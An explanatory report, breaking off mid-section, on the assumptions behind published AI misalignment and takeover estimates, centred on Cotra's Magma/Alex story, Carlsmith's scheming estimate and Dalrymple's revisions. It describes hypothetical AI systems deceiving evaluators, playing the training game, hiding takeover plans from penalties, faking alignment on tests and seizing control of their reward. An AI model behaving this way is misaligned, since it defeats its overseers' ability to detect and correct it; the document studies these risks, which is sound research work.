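# What misalignment estimates assume about how AI developers behave

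## What a misalignment estimate conditions on

AI alignment is the field of research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Researchers in the field, and lately the heads of AI companies, publish estimates of how likely that effort is to fail, or how likely the failure is to end in catastrophe. Such an estimate often consists of a percentage and a short qualifying phrase like "by default" or "absent further progress". The phrase matters because the danger from an advanced system depends partly on which safety methods its builders have, whether they use them, and whether they stop when something looks wrong. The phrase is often the only clue to what the author assumed about these things.

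Published estimates vary widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected several in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, brought the subject to a mass audience. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has put the odds of extinction at 10–20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Ajeya Cotra (2022) argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* that misaligned AI is more likely than not to take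 over if three assumptions hold.

Dalrymple's figure is for a case where alignment research makes no further progress, Cotra's is for one where companies race ahead with only basic precautions, and the figures in Axios come with no stated assumptions. The estimates therefore can't simply be read as positions on one scale, with Dalrymple near the calm end and Cotra near the other, though some of the spread probably is disagreement of that kind. Two people could agree about every technical fact and still publish 5% and 40% if one had careful developers in mind and the other had hurried ones.

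### What the number is a probability of

Part of the confusion is over which event is being estimated. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by an international group of experts, defines it similarly as a "propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values". Takeover means that AI systems gain control from humans against their will. Scheming means that a system performs well in training in order to gain power later.

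Misalignment, scheming, takeover and extinction are different events, and an estimate of one can't be used as an estimate of another. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes models that care only about scoring well on the task in front of them. Such a model is misaligned, and it may fake good behaviour to get its score, but it is not scheming, because it has no plan to gain power later. It might still attempt a takeover if that were the way to a high score. A scheming model, on the other hand, may never get an opportunity to take over. The probability of takeover could therefore be higher or lower than the probability of scheming, and extinction is a separate event from either.

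Isaac King argued in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that people use "p(doom)", the popular shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, to mean different things. It can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years. It can also mean the chance that everyone dies soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) arrives, given that it does arrive. King estimated that there were about ten more meanings. Fixing the event and the date would remove much of this ambiguity, but the condition, such as AGI arriving, would still need to be specified, and that is harder.

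### Conditional and overall estimates

In this report, an estimate's baseline is the course of events it assumes, including how developers behave. A conditional estimate is a probability that applies only if its baseline occurs. An overall estimate averages over everything developers might do, so it doesn't have this condition.

An inspector might be 90% sure that a bridge will fall within twenty years if nobody maintains it, and still expect it to stand because she expects the council to maintain it. Her 90% is a conditional estimate, so pointing out that councils maintain bridges doesn't refute it. Carlsmith's figure of about 25% for scheming is also conditional. So is a prediction that Axios quoted from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board. He expects a permanent loss of control over superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if it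 arrives "without more robust alignment", but he gave no number for how likely that condition is.

The forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* describes why Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objects to trading such numbers at all. One of his objections is that the useful quantity is "action-conditional doom", the risk given a particular course of action. The post itself makes a milder recommendation, which is to at least separate the risk "under present conditions using present techniques" from the risk all things considered. It recommends this because the difficulty of handling superintelligence and the competence with which humanity will handle it are fairly different questions. Someone who thinks the problem is easy but expects people to be careless may arrive at the same overall figure as someone who thinks it is hard but expects people to be careful.

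### Four questions to ask of any figure

"Present conditions" is still a bundle. For the conduct of developers, four questions take most of it apart:

1. Which alignment techniques exist?
2. How diligently do developers use them?
3. What do developers do when they see a warning sign?
4. How strong is the pressure from competitors?

Carlsmith's figure assumes what he calls baseline methods, for example pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings steer the model towards behaviour they approve of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well under attack and in unfamiliar situations, and interpretability tools, which are meant to give firmer assurance about a model's properties, though current ones are rarely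 competitive in practice. An estimate that assumes only today's techniques is conditional on something different from one that allows for another decade of research. One commenter on the forum post argued that developers will not build superintelligence with present techniques, so a figure that assumes them may drastically overstate the risk.

Whether developers apply alignment techniques diligently is a separate question from whether they have them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, risk management varies widely between the leading companies, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, thinks safe, aligned AI is possible but does not expect companies to deliver it without regulation. Someone with that view should give a low estimate of misalignment if developers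 do everything they know how to do, and a much higher one for the world as it is. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told the same outlet that risk seems to him "very elastic to how much people try".

A warning sign is observed behaviour that gives evidence of dangerous misalignment before it does irreversible harm. Suppose a company catches its model trying to gain access it should not have. It could withdraw the model and look for the cause, or penalise the behaviour in training and carry on. Cotra argues that penalising an attempt to seize control is likely to make the model more patient and calculating, which would make later warning signs harder for researchers to see. If she is right, a company could respond promptly to every sign and still end up worse off. An estimate therefore needs an assumption about how the company responds, not just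 whether it does. It also needs the assumption that signs appear, and Carlsmith points out that schemers would pretend to be aligned on tests designed to expose them.

Some companies have partly set out in writing what they would do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises it, the company would halt further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until specified safeguards are in place. That threshold mostly concerns a model's capabilities rather than its inclinations. Outside checks on whether companies follow such frameworks remain limited.

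The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 says that competitive pressures "may partly determine" the risk of losing control. Cotra goes further. If enormously powerful systems are possible, she expects someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race to build them, and everyone else to feel at least some pressure to get there first. Much of this pressure acts through the other answers, by leaving less time for research and testing and making it harder to pause. Competition still needs a separate answer, because an author can describe one careful company in detail without assuming anything about its rivals. A commenter on the forum post mentions thinking about the risk given a leading company that is "responsible" and has three years of lead. Responsibility is an assumption about diligence and the lead is one about competition, so an equally responsible company with only three weeks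 of lead would need a different estimate.

The phrase "absent further alignment progress", which is close to the one attached to Dalrymple's figure, specifies only which techniques exist, namely those available on the day of writing. One reader may picture companies that run every known test on every model and withdraw a model at the first hint of deception, while another may picture companies that rush the same methods to keep a release date. Both pictures fit the phrase equally well, because neither includes further alignment progress. Each reader will probably assume whatever behavior matches their existing opinion of AI companies.

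Even the answer about techniques is a little ambiguous. Greenblatt said that basic methods of scalable oversight, which help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. If a company spent next year getting these known methods to work well, it is unclear from the phrase whether that would count as progress.

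Broader phrases have a different weakness, which is ambiguity. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose...*, gives at least a 25% probability of extinction "on the current trajectory". This answers all four questions only if the reader knows what the trajectory is, and whether it means that developers keep behaving as they do now or that their behavior keeps changing as it has been.

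### From conditional estimates to an overall one

The relation between the two kinds of estimate is the law of total probability. Let *M* be the event in question, say a takeover by some fixed date, and let *b* stand for a baseline. Then

P(M) = Σ_b P(b) × P(M | b)

P(M) is the overall estimate. P(b) is the probability that events follow baseline *b*, which is mostly a judgement about companies, governments and markets. P(M | b) is the conditional estimate, the probability of *M* given *b*, and most of the technical judgement goes into it. The sign Σ_b means to multiply P(b) by P(M | b) for every baseline and add the results. The baselines must not overlap and must together cover everything that could happen. *M* must be the same event throughout.

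This example uses only two baselines. In one, developers are careful, meaning they use the methods they have and stop when they see a warning sign. In the other, they are hurried. The three forecasters below are invented.

| Forecaster | Chance that developers are careful | Risk if careful | Risk if hurried | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | 40% | 26% |
| B | 80% | 5% | 40% | 12% |
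| C | 40% | 20% | 30% | 26% |

For A the sum is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.02 + 0.24 = 0.26. A and B agree completely about AI, but their overall figures differ by more than a factor of two because B thinks developers are less likely to hurry. If A published "40%, if developers hurry" and B published "12%", an onlooker would wrongly infer a large technical dispute.

A and C, by contrast, have the same overall figure, but A believes careful conduct removes 35 percentage points of risk and C believes it removes 10. They would disagree about almost any proposal to make developers more careful. This illustrates another of Yudkowsky's objections in the forum post, that people with the same numbers may have wildly different models.

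Developers may be careful because the warning signs have been alarming, and alarming signs are more likely if the underlying problem is hard. Learning that developers turned out to be careful would then be good news about the developers, but also weak evidence that the problem is hard. The probability used in the formula has to reflect that evidence. An author who simply stipulates careful developers and asks what happens next leaves it out. The resulting estimate is a better guide to what carefulness achieves, but it can't be used directly in the formula.

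### Why choose a baseline nobody expects

Cotra deliberately published an estimate for a baseline she does not believe in. She assumes that companies race forward and that their safety effort is naive, because her conversations about the likelihood of takeover kept turning into conversations about how people would respond to warning signs, or whether anyone would build such powerful systems at all. Holding developers' conduct fixed isolates the technical question of what this way of training would produce if nobody took more than the obvious precautions.

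The answer also helps direct safety work. If a takeover is likely under basic precautions, additional measures have to break a particular step in the story, and researchers can ask which step each proposed measure breaks. The answer also helps show where people disagree. Cotra had spoken to machine learning researchers who thought her simplified scenario was much more likely than she did, but thought the risk of power-seeking, misaligned models was much smaller. That disagreement must be about what the training does, since it can hardly be about whether companies will behave well. Comparing only overall estimates would have hidden it.

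Climate science has a settled version of this practice. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the UN climate panel's Fifth Assessment Report, defines baseline scenarios as those that assume no mitigation policies beyond the ones already in force, legislated or planned. These scenarios are "not intended to be predictions of the future". Modellers compare them with mitigation scenarios to show what the extra policy achieves. According to the glossary, the older name, "business as usual", has fallen out of favour because it is hard to imagine what that would mean over a century.

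A baseline serves the same purpose in a misalignment estimate as in a climate model, but the facts behind it are much harder to get. A climate modeller can look up which policies are in force, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers have limited access to information about how AI developers test for and monitor emerging risks. An author who uses "what companies do now" as a baseline has to describe those practices, because readers cannot look them up.

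Estimates based on unrealistic baselines are also easy to misread when quoted. The commenter who objected to "present techniques" did not mind questions about situations more dangerous than the expected one, but worried that one person would quote the answer to the question as stated and someone else would take it for a forecast of where current events are heading. For some forecasters, the two are extremely different. Cotra's "more likely than not" could be misread this way if it is repeated without its three assumptions.

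## A racing company with a naive safety effort: Cotra's 2022 argument

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures*, was writing about transformative AI, by which she means AI powerful enough to bring about a very different future through an explosion in scientific and technical research. At the time she worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The most straightforward route she could imagine is a method she calls human feedback on diverse tasks, or HFDT. A company takes one large neural network and trains it on many kinds of difficult work by reinforcement learning, which means that the network receives a score (the reward) and training adjusts it to earn more. Human judgements supply much of the reward, and automatic measures, like the score in a game, supply the rest. The three assumptions behind her estimate that takeover is more likely than not are:

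- **Racing forward.** AI companies try aggressively to train the most powerful models they can, and they don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity if they were so inclined.
- **HFDT scales far.** Larger models, trained this way on more and harder tasks, eventually become able to advance frontier science on their own, and then go on getting more powerful. The company never has to change its basic method.
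- **Naive safety effort.** Companies work hard to make models behave well in day-to-day situations, but they are not especially vigilant about takeover and take only the most basic and obvious steps against it.

Cotra considers the assumption about HFDT plausible but doesn't defend it. She makes the other two assumptions "not because I believe they are true", and together they determine most of the developer behaviour that a baseline must specify. In her scenario, companies use the training methods of 2022, put a lot of effort into their models' everyday behaviour and little into preventing takeover, penalise misbehaviour when they catch it, and keep going whatever their rivals do.

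The only probability Cotra gives for the claim is "more likely than not," and she doesn't attach a date to it. She says she is not confident that even this narrow claim is right.

### A deliberately simple story

Cotra argues by telling a story about an invented company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Magma trains Alex from scratch in one giant run, inside a laboratory setting where engineers can easily shut it down or go back to an older version. Magma releases copies only after this training, into a world that AI has not yet changed much. Cotra thinks events are very unlikely to follow exactly this course. She expects slower progress, with companies training their models continuously while customers use them.

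She still thinks a more realistic story would reach the same conclusion unless it changed one of the three assumptions. This is a strong claim, because time also seems to matter. In the comments on *The problem*, a LessWrong post, one participant judged that takeover would look about three times less likely with a three-year window of work on nearly human-level systems. Cotra herself says her short timeline makes the story scarier because it leaves less time to develop safer training methods.

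But I think the two views are compatible. A company that makes only a naive safety effort would not spend three extra years on safer training methods, so the extra time mostly helps by giving companies a chance to move beyond a naive effort.

### Training Alex

Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in many kinds of data, and then to imitate what a person would do at a computer. It then uses reinforcement learning on tasks like competition mathematics, strategy games, software, factual questions and business advice. Cotra calls this the baseline version of HFDT because each method had already helped to produce leading models by 2022. Alex is larger than those models and trains on more varied and difficult tasks.

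In this story, Magma also tries quite hard to make Alex safe. Evaluators reward honest and helpful conduct and penalise harmful conduct. When researchers notice a problem, such as deceptive answers to a certain kind of question, they change the training data or the rewards, train again, and test Alex on new opportunities to misbehave. Cotra expects this to work on everything the researchers can understand and test for. Eventually, Alex passes every safety test Magma can devise. The naive safety effort assumption applies here because Magma treats good behaviour on its tests as the goal.

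By this point Alex understands the world broadly and can make creative long-range plans. The argument assumes that HFDT scales far, so such training could produce these abilities. It also assumes that Magma is racing forward, so Magma would want them, since a company trying to automate science would not settle for a model that couldn't find clever ways to reach difficult goals.

Alex also comes to understand its own situation. It works with people all day, reads about machine learning, and writes the kind of code that Magma uses to train models. Cotra compares it to a literature student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading. Magma could try to hide the relevant facts, but she thinks hiding enough of them would destroy much of Alex's economic value, and neither a racing company nor a naive one would accept that loss.

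### Playing the training game

Human evaluators make systematic mistakes, so a dishonest answer sometimes earns more reward than an honest one. Cotra's example is a version of Alex trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would score better by concealing that the Earth goes round the Sun. Magma's evaluators presumably have blind spots too. A model that understood those blind spots, and that training had pushed towards high reward, would make its behaviour look as good as possible while knowingly going against its designers' intentions whenever that earned more reward. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

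This does limited harm in the laboratory, and Cotra points out that students, advertisers and politicians do similar things. She worries because the training never favoured straightforward honesty, so Magma can't tell from its tests what Alex would do with more power.

In her *Appendices*, Cotra considers the simple measures that a naive company like Magma might take to improve the training. She argues that each one changes the training game but gives Alex no reason to stop playing it.

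| Measure | Why Cotra expects it to fall short |
|---|---|
| Better-informed evaluators | Some group is always the best that Magma can hire, and Alex can play to that group's errors |
| Prompts asking Alex to act as a very wise person would | Alex can act as its evaluators imagine such a person would |
| Reasons for every action | This works well in mathematics, but in policy or economics a persuasive argument may be wrong |
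| More varied training situations | Alex becomes less sure who is judging it, but flattery works on most people, and the variety exercises its planning |
| Staged temptations, with a penalty for giving in | Alex grows more cautious, but can recognise a real opportunity if spotting it takes knowledge that no human has |

Honesty would do as well as gaming only if Magma removed every training situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would earn more reward. Even then, it would be unclear which strategy Alex would develop.

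Some researchers think training would favour honesty anyway, partly because telling the truth may be simpler than keeping up a lie. Cotra replies in *Appendices* that people also find lying difficult, but often do it when the payoff is high. These researchers also suggest that Alex may pick up an aversion to cheating while it is still too weak to cheat well. She answers that the aversion would have to survive steady rewards for deception. Others point out that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, has repeatedly worked better than theory suggested it would. Her reply is that when gradient descent works "surprisingly well", it produces a model that earns high reward, which is the outcome she worries about.

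These replies show that optimists can't count on honesty, but they don't show that Alex would turn out dishonest. Cotra says she would be moved if researchers could predict, many times and in different domains, the particular way in which training will fail to find the best-rewarded behaviour. That is a very demanding standard, and an optimist could be right about Alex's honesty without meeting it. This dispute is entirely about the technology, however, so someone who sides with the optimists should lower the probability of takeover within Cotra's baseline, whatever they believe about AI companies.

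### Deployment and loss of control

Once Alex passes its tests, Magma releases hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to do research. Their work speeds up further work, because better chips let Magma run more copies, profits pay for more hardware, and the copies improve their own training. Magma's staff still send rewards, but they understand less and less of what they are rewarding. Cotra likens them to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The staff end up judging by crude signs, such as whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

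The assumption that the company races forward matters most at this stage. A company would keep more of its ability to judge and correct its models if it stopped at a weaker one, or if it released a few copies and waited until it understood their work. Cotra explicitly assumes that Magma does not try to halt the process, and adds that the company might not be able to.

As long as people can correct the rewards, the copies of Alex score best by pleasing people. Once the copies are strong enough to win a conflict, they could get more reward by seizing and defending the computers that record it. Cotra doesn't think the conclusion depends on Alex caring about reward as such, because almost any other ambitious goal would also be easier to pursue without human control. She grants that Alex might have come to care about helping people, and that this is more likely than a random goal because helpfulness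 earned reward early on. But many other drives also earned reward, and all of them would have led to the same good behaviour in the laboratory. Magma can't tell these drives apart, again because its safety effort is naive.

In Cotra's account, takeover results from Alex successfully applying what it learned in training to new circumstances. Larger models usually do this better, which helps with many ordinary safety problems, but Cotra expects it to make this one worse.

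### What the baseline leaves out

The story leaves out much of what alignment researchers were already working on. Magma gives feedback on Alex's actions and their results, but never on its internal computation. In principle it could, either by learning to read the model's "thoughts" or by penalizing suspicious patterns of processing during training. Magma also doesn't use advanced forms of assisted oversight, such as debate, in which models argue before a human judge, and amplification, in which people use AI help to break a hard judgement into easier ones. By "advanced" Cotra means versions that reliably let supervision keep up with the model. She says there was no strong evidence that such versions were feasible, and that if they were, some risk would remain, though of a different kind.

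*Appendices* has a longer list of omitted measures:

- training only models too weak to take control, and using their advice to solve alignment or to design international bans on stronger ones
- searching for inputs that fool a model into thinking a takeover is possible, and selecting against models that take the bait
- teaching evaluators to resist manipulation, and to reward honest procedure more than good results
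- tightening computer security, so that models can't tamper with their own rewards
- setting different models to watch one another, for example by rewarding some for exposing others' takeover plans

Several of these measures would not slow a company down much. Better security and better-trained evaluators cost money, but Magma could pay for both and still race. A company could therefore meet the racing forward assumption but not the naive safety effort one, and Cotra's estimate would not apply to it.

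Cotra's baseline also depends on the date. It excludes any technique that nobody had yet used successfully to train a leading model, though she admits that the boundary is fuzzy. Even in 2022, a model that searched the web on its evaluators' behalf arguably provided a simple form of amplification. If companies later adopt such techniques routinely, a company that follows only routine practice may fall outside her baseline even if it isn't worried about takeover.

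In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a later story by Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's manager at the time, companies also provoke bad behaviour in order to penalise it. One reader objected that, for most of the failures described, it would be easier to put hard-coded limits on what a model can output. That may be right for a narrow product, but it is harder to see how it would work for Alex, which Magma built to do anything a scientist can do at a computer. Tight limits would remove much of what a racing company wanted from it.

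### Penalising a warning sign

If Alex miscalculates and Magma catches it planning violence or getting round the company's security, Cotra assumes that Magma does the easiest thing. It gives the behaviour a large negative reward, finds and penalises similar cases in old records, and builds artificial situations to train the tendency out. She expects the rate of detectable bad behaviour to fall dramatically as a result.

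But the rate could fall for either of two reasons. Alex may have lost the inclination to seize control, or it may have learned not to try when people could find out and punish it later. Magma's records would look the same in both cases. Cotra thinks the second reason is more likely, because Magma can only penalise what it discovers. If Alex steals a little computing power, an audit might expose the theft a month later and lead to a penalty, but a swift and successful coup carries no such risk because nobody could change the rewards afterwards. The penalties therefore discourage the small, premature attempts that would have served as further warnings.

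Some simple arithmetic, which is not Cotra's, illustrates the point. Let continued good behaviour be worth 0 to the model, a successful takeover *G*, and a failed attempt −*L*. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its expected value is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

A heavier penalty for failure makes the model wait until it is more confident of success. If the penalty is as large as the prize, the attempt is worthwhile above a 50% chance of success. If the penalty is nine times as large, the chance must be above 90%.

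The same formula shows that a penalty can deter an attempt permanently, as long as *p* never reaches the threshold. In Cotra's story, *p* reaches the threshold because Magma keeps making Alex more powerful. In her argument, patience therefore leads to takeover only if the company also races forward. A company that penalised the behaviour and stopped making the model more capable might keep a patient model waiting indefinitely. She also concedes, in *Appendices*, that staged temptations would probably stop Alex from trying some things it could have got away with, since it can't always tell a trap from an opportunity.

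Cotra mentions shutting Alex down only in a footnote, where she says that Magma could do it but that it could be extremely costly under competition. Unless Magma has an enormous lead, refusing to deploy Alex indefinitely probably means that someone else deploys a similar, perhaps more dangerous, system. So a company in her baseline may respond to every warning sign promptly and in good faith, but it doesn't shut down the model it has caught, even though a shutdown is the response most likely to stop it.

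The footnote deals with an indefinite refusal, but Magma has less drastic options. It could hold Alex back for six months, or return to an older version and retrain it using one of the methods the baseline omits. Such a delay would put Magma at much less of a disadvantage to competitors. Whether it would help depends on what the company did with the time, and Carlsmith has separate reasons for doubting that warnings would be enough. Companies have since had real warnings, and Cotra has helped investigate one, an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

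### Might companies behave this way anyway?

Cotra doesn't assert her two assumptions about how AI developers behave, but she thinks they could be accurate. One reason is that ordinary safety training would deal with the problems that keep a product off the market: prejudiced speech, encouragement of self-harm and costly mistakes like deleting a codebase. A company with a sincere general commitment to ethics could fix all of these and conclude that deployment was the responsible choice.

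The evidence may also stay ambiguous. If researchers keep finding bad behaviour, training it out and finding less, the method may be working, or the model may have learned to anticipate the tests. Nobody can safely test a model by giving it a real opportunity to overthrow civilisation, and a sufficiently capable model might recognise a fake one. Cotra expects strong pressure to read such evidence optimistically, because the systems could help cure diseases and could give any country or company that pulled ahead a drastic advantage. If some developers race, the least cautious may set the pace, and then the safety effort that matters would effectively be naive as well.

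These reasons make the baseline believable but not probable. Ambiguity explains why companies might carry on after weak or disputed evidence, but of the reasons given, only competition could explain why Magma carries on after catching Alex in premeditated violence. Competition also explains a refusal to stop better than it explains a failure to take precautions that need few resources. Cotra's partial answer is that debate and similar methods may need more computation or data than ordinary training, which would tempt a hurried company to skimp on them. That applies mainly to the measures on her list that need substantial resources.

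The point about the least cautious developer also needs more support. One reckless company could be enough for a takeover, but only if its models could succeed even though more careful companies have strong models too. Cotra mentions that models almost as capable as Alex might help people supervise it, though she thinks turning that into a workable strategy is far from easy. She also reports that some researchers at leading companies share her worries and are working on safer training, and she thinks worldwide coordination is possible with a lot of preparation. These points don't refute her baseline, but they mean that its probability needs a separate argument, and she doesn't offer a figure.

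If a reader accepts Cotra's argument and thinks there is a 20% chance that all three assumptions hold, the argument adds more than 10 percentage points to their overall probability of takeover. At an 80% chance, it adds more than 40. Any risk of takeover if the assumptions fail comes on top of that.

### How the conditions get lost

The full title is *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. "Without specific countermeasures" refers to the naive safety effort, and "the easiest path" loosely refers to HFDT. No part of the title refers to racing forward, so a reader who knows only the title could reasonably think the claim covers companies that stop when they see danger. The abstract in one online bibliography's entry for Cotra doesn't correct this, because it is just her opening paragraph about how soon transformative AI might arrive.

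Karnofsky kept more of the argument's structure in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*. He argued that if today's development methods lead directly to powerful enough systems, disaster is likely "by default (in the absence of specific countermeasures)". He kept the condition about methods and moved the one about safety effort into parentheses.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) refers to reasonable arguments for expecting misalignment and then takeover as the "default" outcome "without concerted efforts to prevent it", and the footnote cites only Cotra. This condition resembles Cotra's assumption of a naive safety effort but is looser, because Magma makes a substantial effort to keep Alex safe, which some readers would call concerted. The quoted wording also omits the assumption that no company pauses.

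*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, drops Cotra's conditions. It defines loss of control as AI disempowering humanity, with extinction the likely result, and calls this "the default outcome of near-term ASI" (artificial superintelligence). It then refers readers to five earlier works, including Cotra's under its shortened title, but Cotra's argument is about what happens if companies never pause and take only obvious precautions. The team's view may rest on the other four works, and the paper says elsewhere that racing makes signs of danger harder to notice.

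## No new techniques: Carlsmith's 25% and Dalrymple's 5–8%

Cotra made specific assumptions about how companies train their models and how they behave while doing it. Carlsmith, who put the chance of scheming at about 25%, and Dalrymple, who put the chance of extinction at 5–8%, made assumptions mostly about techniques, and neither described a company like Magma.

### The conditions on the 25%

Carlsmith's figure is about one kind of model that comes out of one kind of training. It is the probability that such a model will be scheming. Carlsmith counts a model even if scheming is only a substantial part of why it performs well, or if the power would go to other AI systems. The figure applies only if all of these conditions hold:

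- The model is goal-directed, meaning that it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using its understanding of the world.
- The model is situationally aware, meaning that it knows it is a model in training and what the training rewards.
- The model is somewhat better than humans. He thinks more powerful models carry more risk, because they may be better placed to escape or take over.
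- Developers use baseline methods, and the RLHF covers varied real-world tasks with long time horizons.
- AI development still centres on machine learning, in a social and political environment broadly like that of 2023.
- Developers have no strong interpretability tools that could help them detect or prevent scheming.

Carlsmith doesn't claim that all of this will happen. He says the assumption of goal-directedness is not innocuous, and that he makes it to keep two debates separate. Someone who thinks this training has a 60% chance of producing a goal-directed, situationally aware model, and who accepts his 25%, would put the chance of getting a schemer this way at about 15%. He also says the 25% comes from his "gut" and has no quantitative model behind it.

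Carlsmith's main reason for worry is that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. A model that wanted paperclips, staples or happiness for all time could decide that behaving well in training was the best way to get power, and it would score well whichever of these goals it had. A model that scores well without scheming needs a much more specific goal. But training may not produce each kind of goal in proportion to how many there are. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob will eat when there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The ratio is little help if Bob prefers Mexican food.

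Carlsmith also questions whether scheming would work. A schemer must also reason about when to behave and when to defect, which may hurt its performance. And training keeps changing the model while it schemes. He imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine continually adjusts his brain to make him a better stacker. He might end up caring about bricks, or at least about different charities. If training changes a model's goals in the same way, behaving well in training would be a poor way to protect them.

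### What happens after training

These arguments are about what training does to a model, and the 25% is the chance that training produces a schemer. Carlsmith assumes nothing about whether the company then monitors the model closely, releases it to millions of customers, or withdraws it at the first warning sign. A company that kept its model contained and one that released it the next day could have the same chance of having trained a schemer but face different risks of takeover.

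This separation between training and later conduct isn't quite complete, because a schemer behaves well now in the hope of achieving its goals later. In Carlsmith's account, this plan makes sense only if the model's goals survive until it, or a later model it has influenced, can escape or take over. In his example, GPT-6 is too weak to do this but GPT-8 is strong enough. GPT-6 would have to shape GPT-7's values, GPT-7 would then have to shape GPT-8's, and human monitoring could interrupt this process at any point.

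If a model learned during training that its developer had good security and monitored its systems closely, scheming would seem less worthwhile to it. Developers' care after training might therefore make scheming itself less likely, although Carlsmith notes that a very ambitious model might scheme even with a small chance of success. His estimate has no parameter for this effect. A reader who expects developers to be unusually careful, and models to know it, has some reason to put the probability of scheming below 25%, even if training methods stay the same.

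### Two changes that might lower it

Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to reduce the risk in fairly simple ways, and he names two alongside the estimate. One is to train on shorter tasks. He uses "episode" for the stretch of time over which training pushes a model to do well, and a schemer must care about what happens after the episode ends. Training a model to make money for a company over the next year encourages it to plan far ahead, and he thinks such a model is more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. Companies have obvious commercial reasons to want models like this, but he suspects that a lot of useful work on alignment, interpretability and security could come from models trained on shorter tasks.

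The other change is to do more intensive adversarial training before the model understands its situation. At that stage, a model with long-term goals will sometimes sacrifice reward now for a benefit later, and training will penalise it. Once the model understands that it is in training, it can hide the same goals by behaving well. The timing is difficult because developers would have to know when a model becomes aware of its situation, and it might become aware before it develops the goals they are trying to remove. The tests would also have to be varied enough to expose those goals.

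Neither change requires a scientific breakthrough. A company could adopt both of them while the field as a whole learned nothing new about alignment.

### Dalrymple's revision

The condition on Dalrymple's reduced estimate, "even assuming no further progress is made on alignment", is Transformer's paraphrase. In his own account from January 2026, Dalrymple gives the 5–8% range with a different baseline. In his interview with Vals, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, Dalrymple (known online as davidad) says that "the default trajectory of AI development, including recursive self-improvement" probably leads to systems that could bring the most dangerous period to an acceptable end. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. He calls the remaining 5–8% risk unacceptable.

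If AI systems keep improving their own training, techniques don't stand still. The two statements are compatible, however, if "progress" means additional work by people on alignment. In the dialogue, Dalrymple also lists measures that would reduce the risk further, including formally verified software and better interpretability tools, so the 5–8% may be his estimate without that extra work. But this is an inference, and someone who read only the paraphrase would probably picture something quite different.

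Dalrymple's reasons are mainly about how language models learn. When AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, defeated the champion Lee Sedol, Dalrymple concluded that a machine could acquire dangerous strategic abilities without acquiring any values. Language models changed his mind because they absorb human literature before anyone trains them to pursue goals. In *Dialogue*, a debate with Gabriel Alfour, he says the most efficient route to strategic ability turned out to involve learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. He thinks this makes alignment "much much easier than I had thought".

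Dalrymple says current models are in a "basin", meaning that if they reflected on their values and improved themselves without outside interference, they would more likely than not become good. This doesn't mean they are reliably good already, and he agrees that models in 2026 often try to deceive their users.

The evidence for this is hard for anyone else to check. Dalrymple says existing benchmarks capture the relevant quality poorly, but that people with more than a thousand hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. Alfour replies that models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the prompt, and that people tend to draw out answers that resemble their own psychology. Ivan Vendrov thought that either the models have fooled someone who understands the risks unusually well, or technical alignment is basically solved. A third possibility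 is that Dalrymple is right about today's models but wrong about their successors. Someone replying to Vendrov made roughly this point, doubting that anyone could have enough evidence that the models' present behaviour would persist through a paradigm shift.

By July 2026 Dalrymple had left the UK agency and lowered his figure again. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening* puts it at less than 5%, divided among five dangers. One is that he is wrong about models tending towards wisdom. The others are biological misuse, a military first strike, a clash between two violent coalitions, and competition for land between solar farms and food. Most of these could happen without any failure of alignment, so his probability of extinction from misalignment is presumably lower still. The size of his revision is uncertain. The episode's introduction, written by an AI model,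 says that he started "from the seventies in 2022", whereas Transformer reports that he started at 40–50%. Both could be correct if he revised his estimate more than once.

None of this directly contradicts Carlsmith, and the gap between 25% and 5–8% isn't by itself a disagreement. For example, if 25% of advanced models were schemers and a quarter of those cases ended in extinction, the chance of extinction would be about 6%, in the middle of Dalrymple's January range. The quarter is invented for illustration, and the two authors assume different training.

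### What "no further progress" rules out

The phrase has at least three meanings, and each leaves developers free to do different things:

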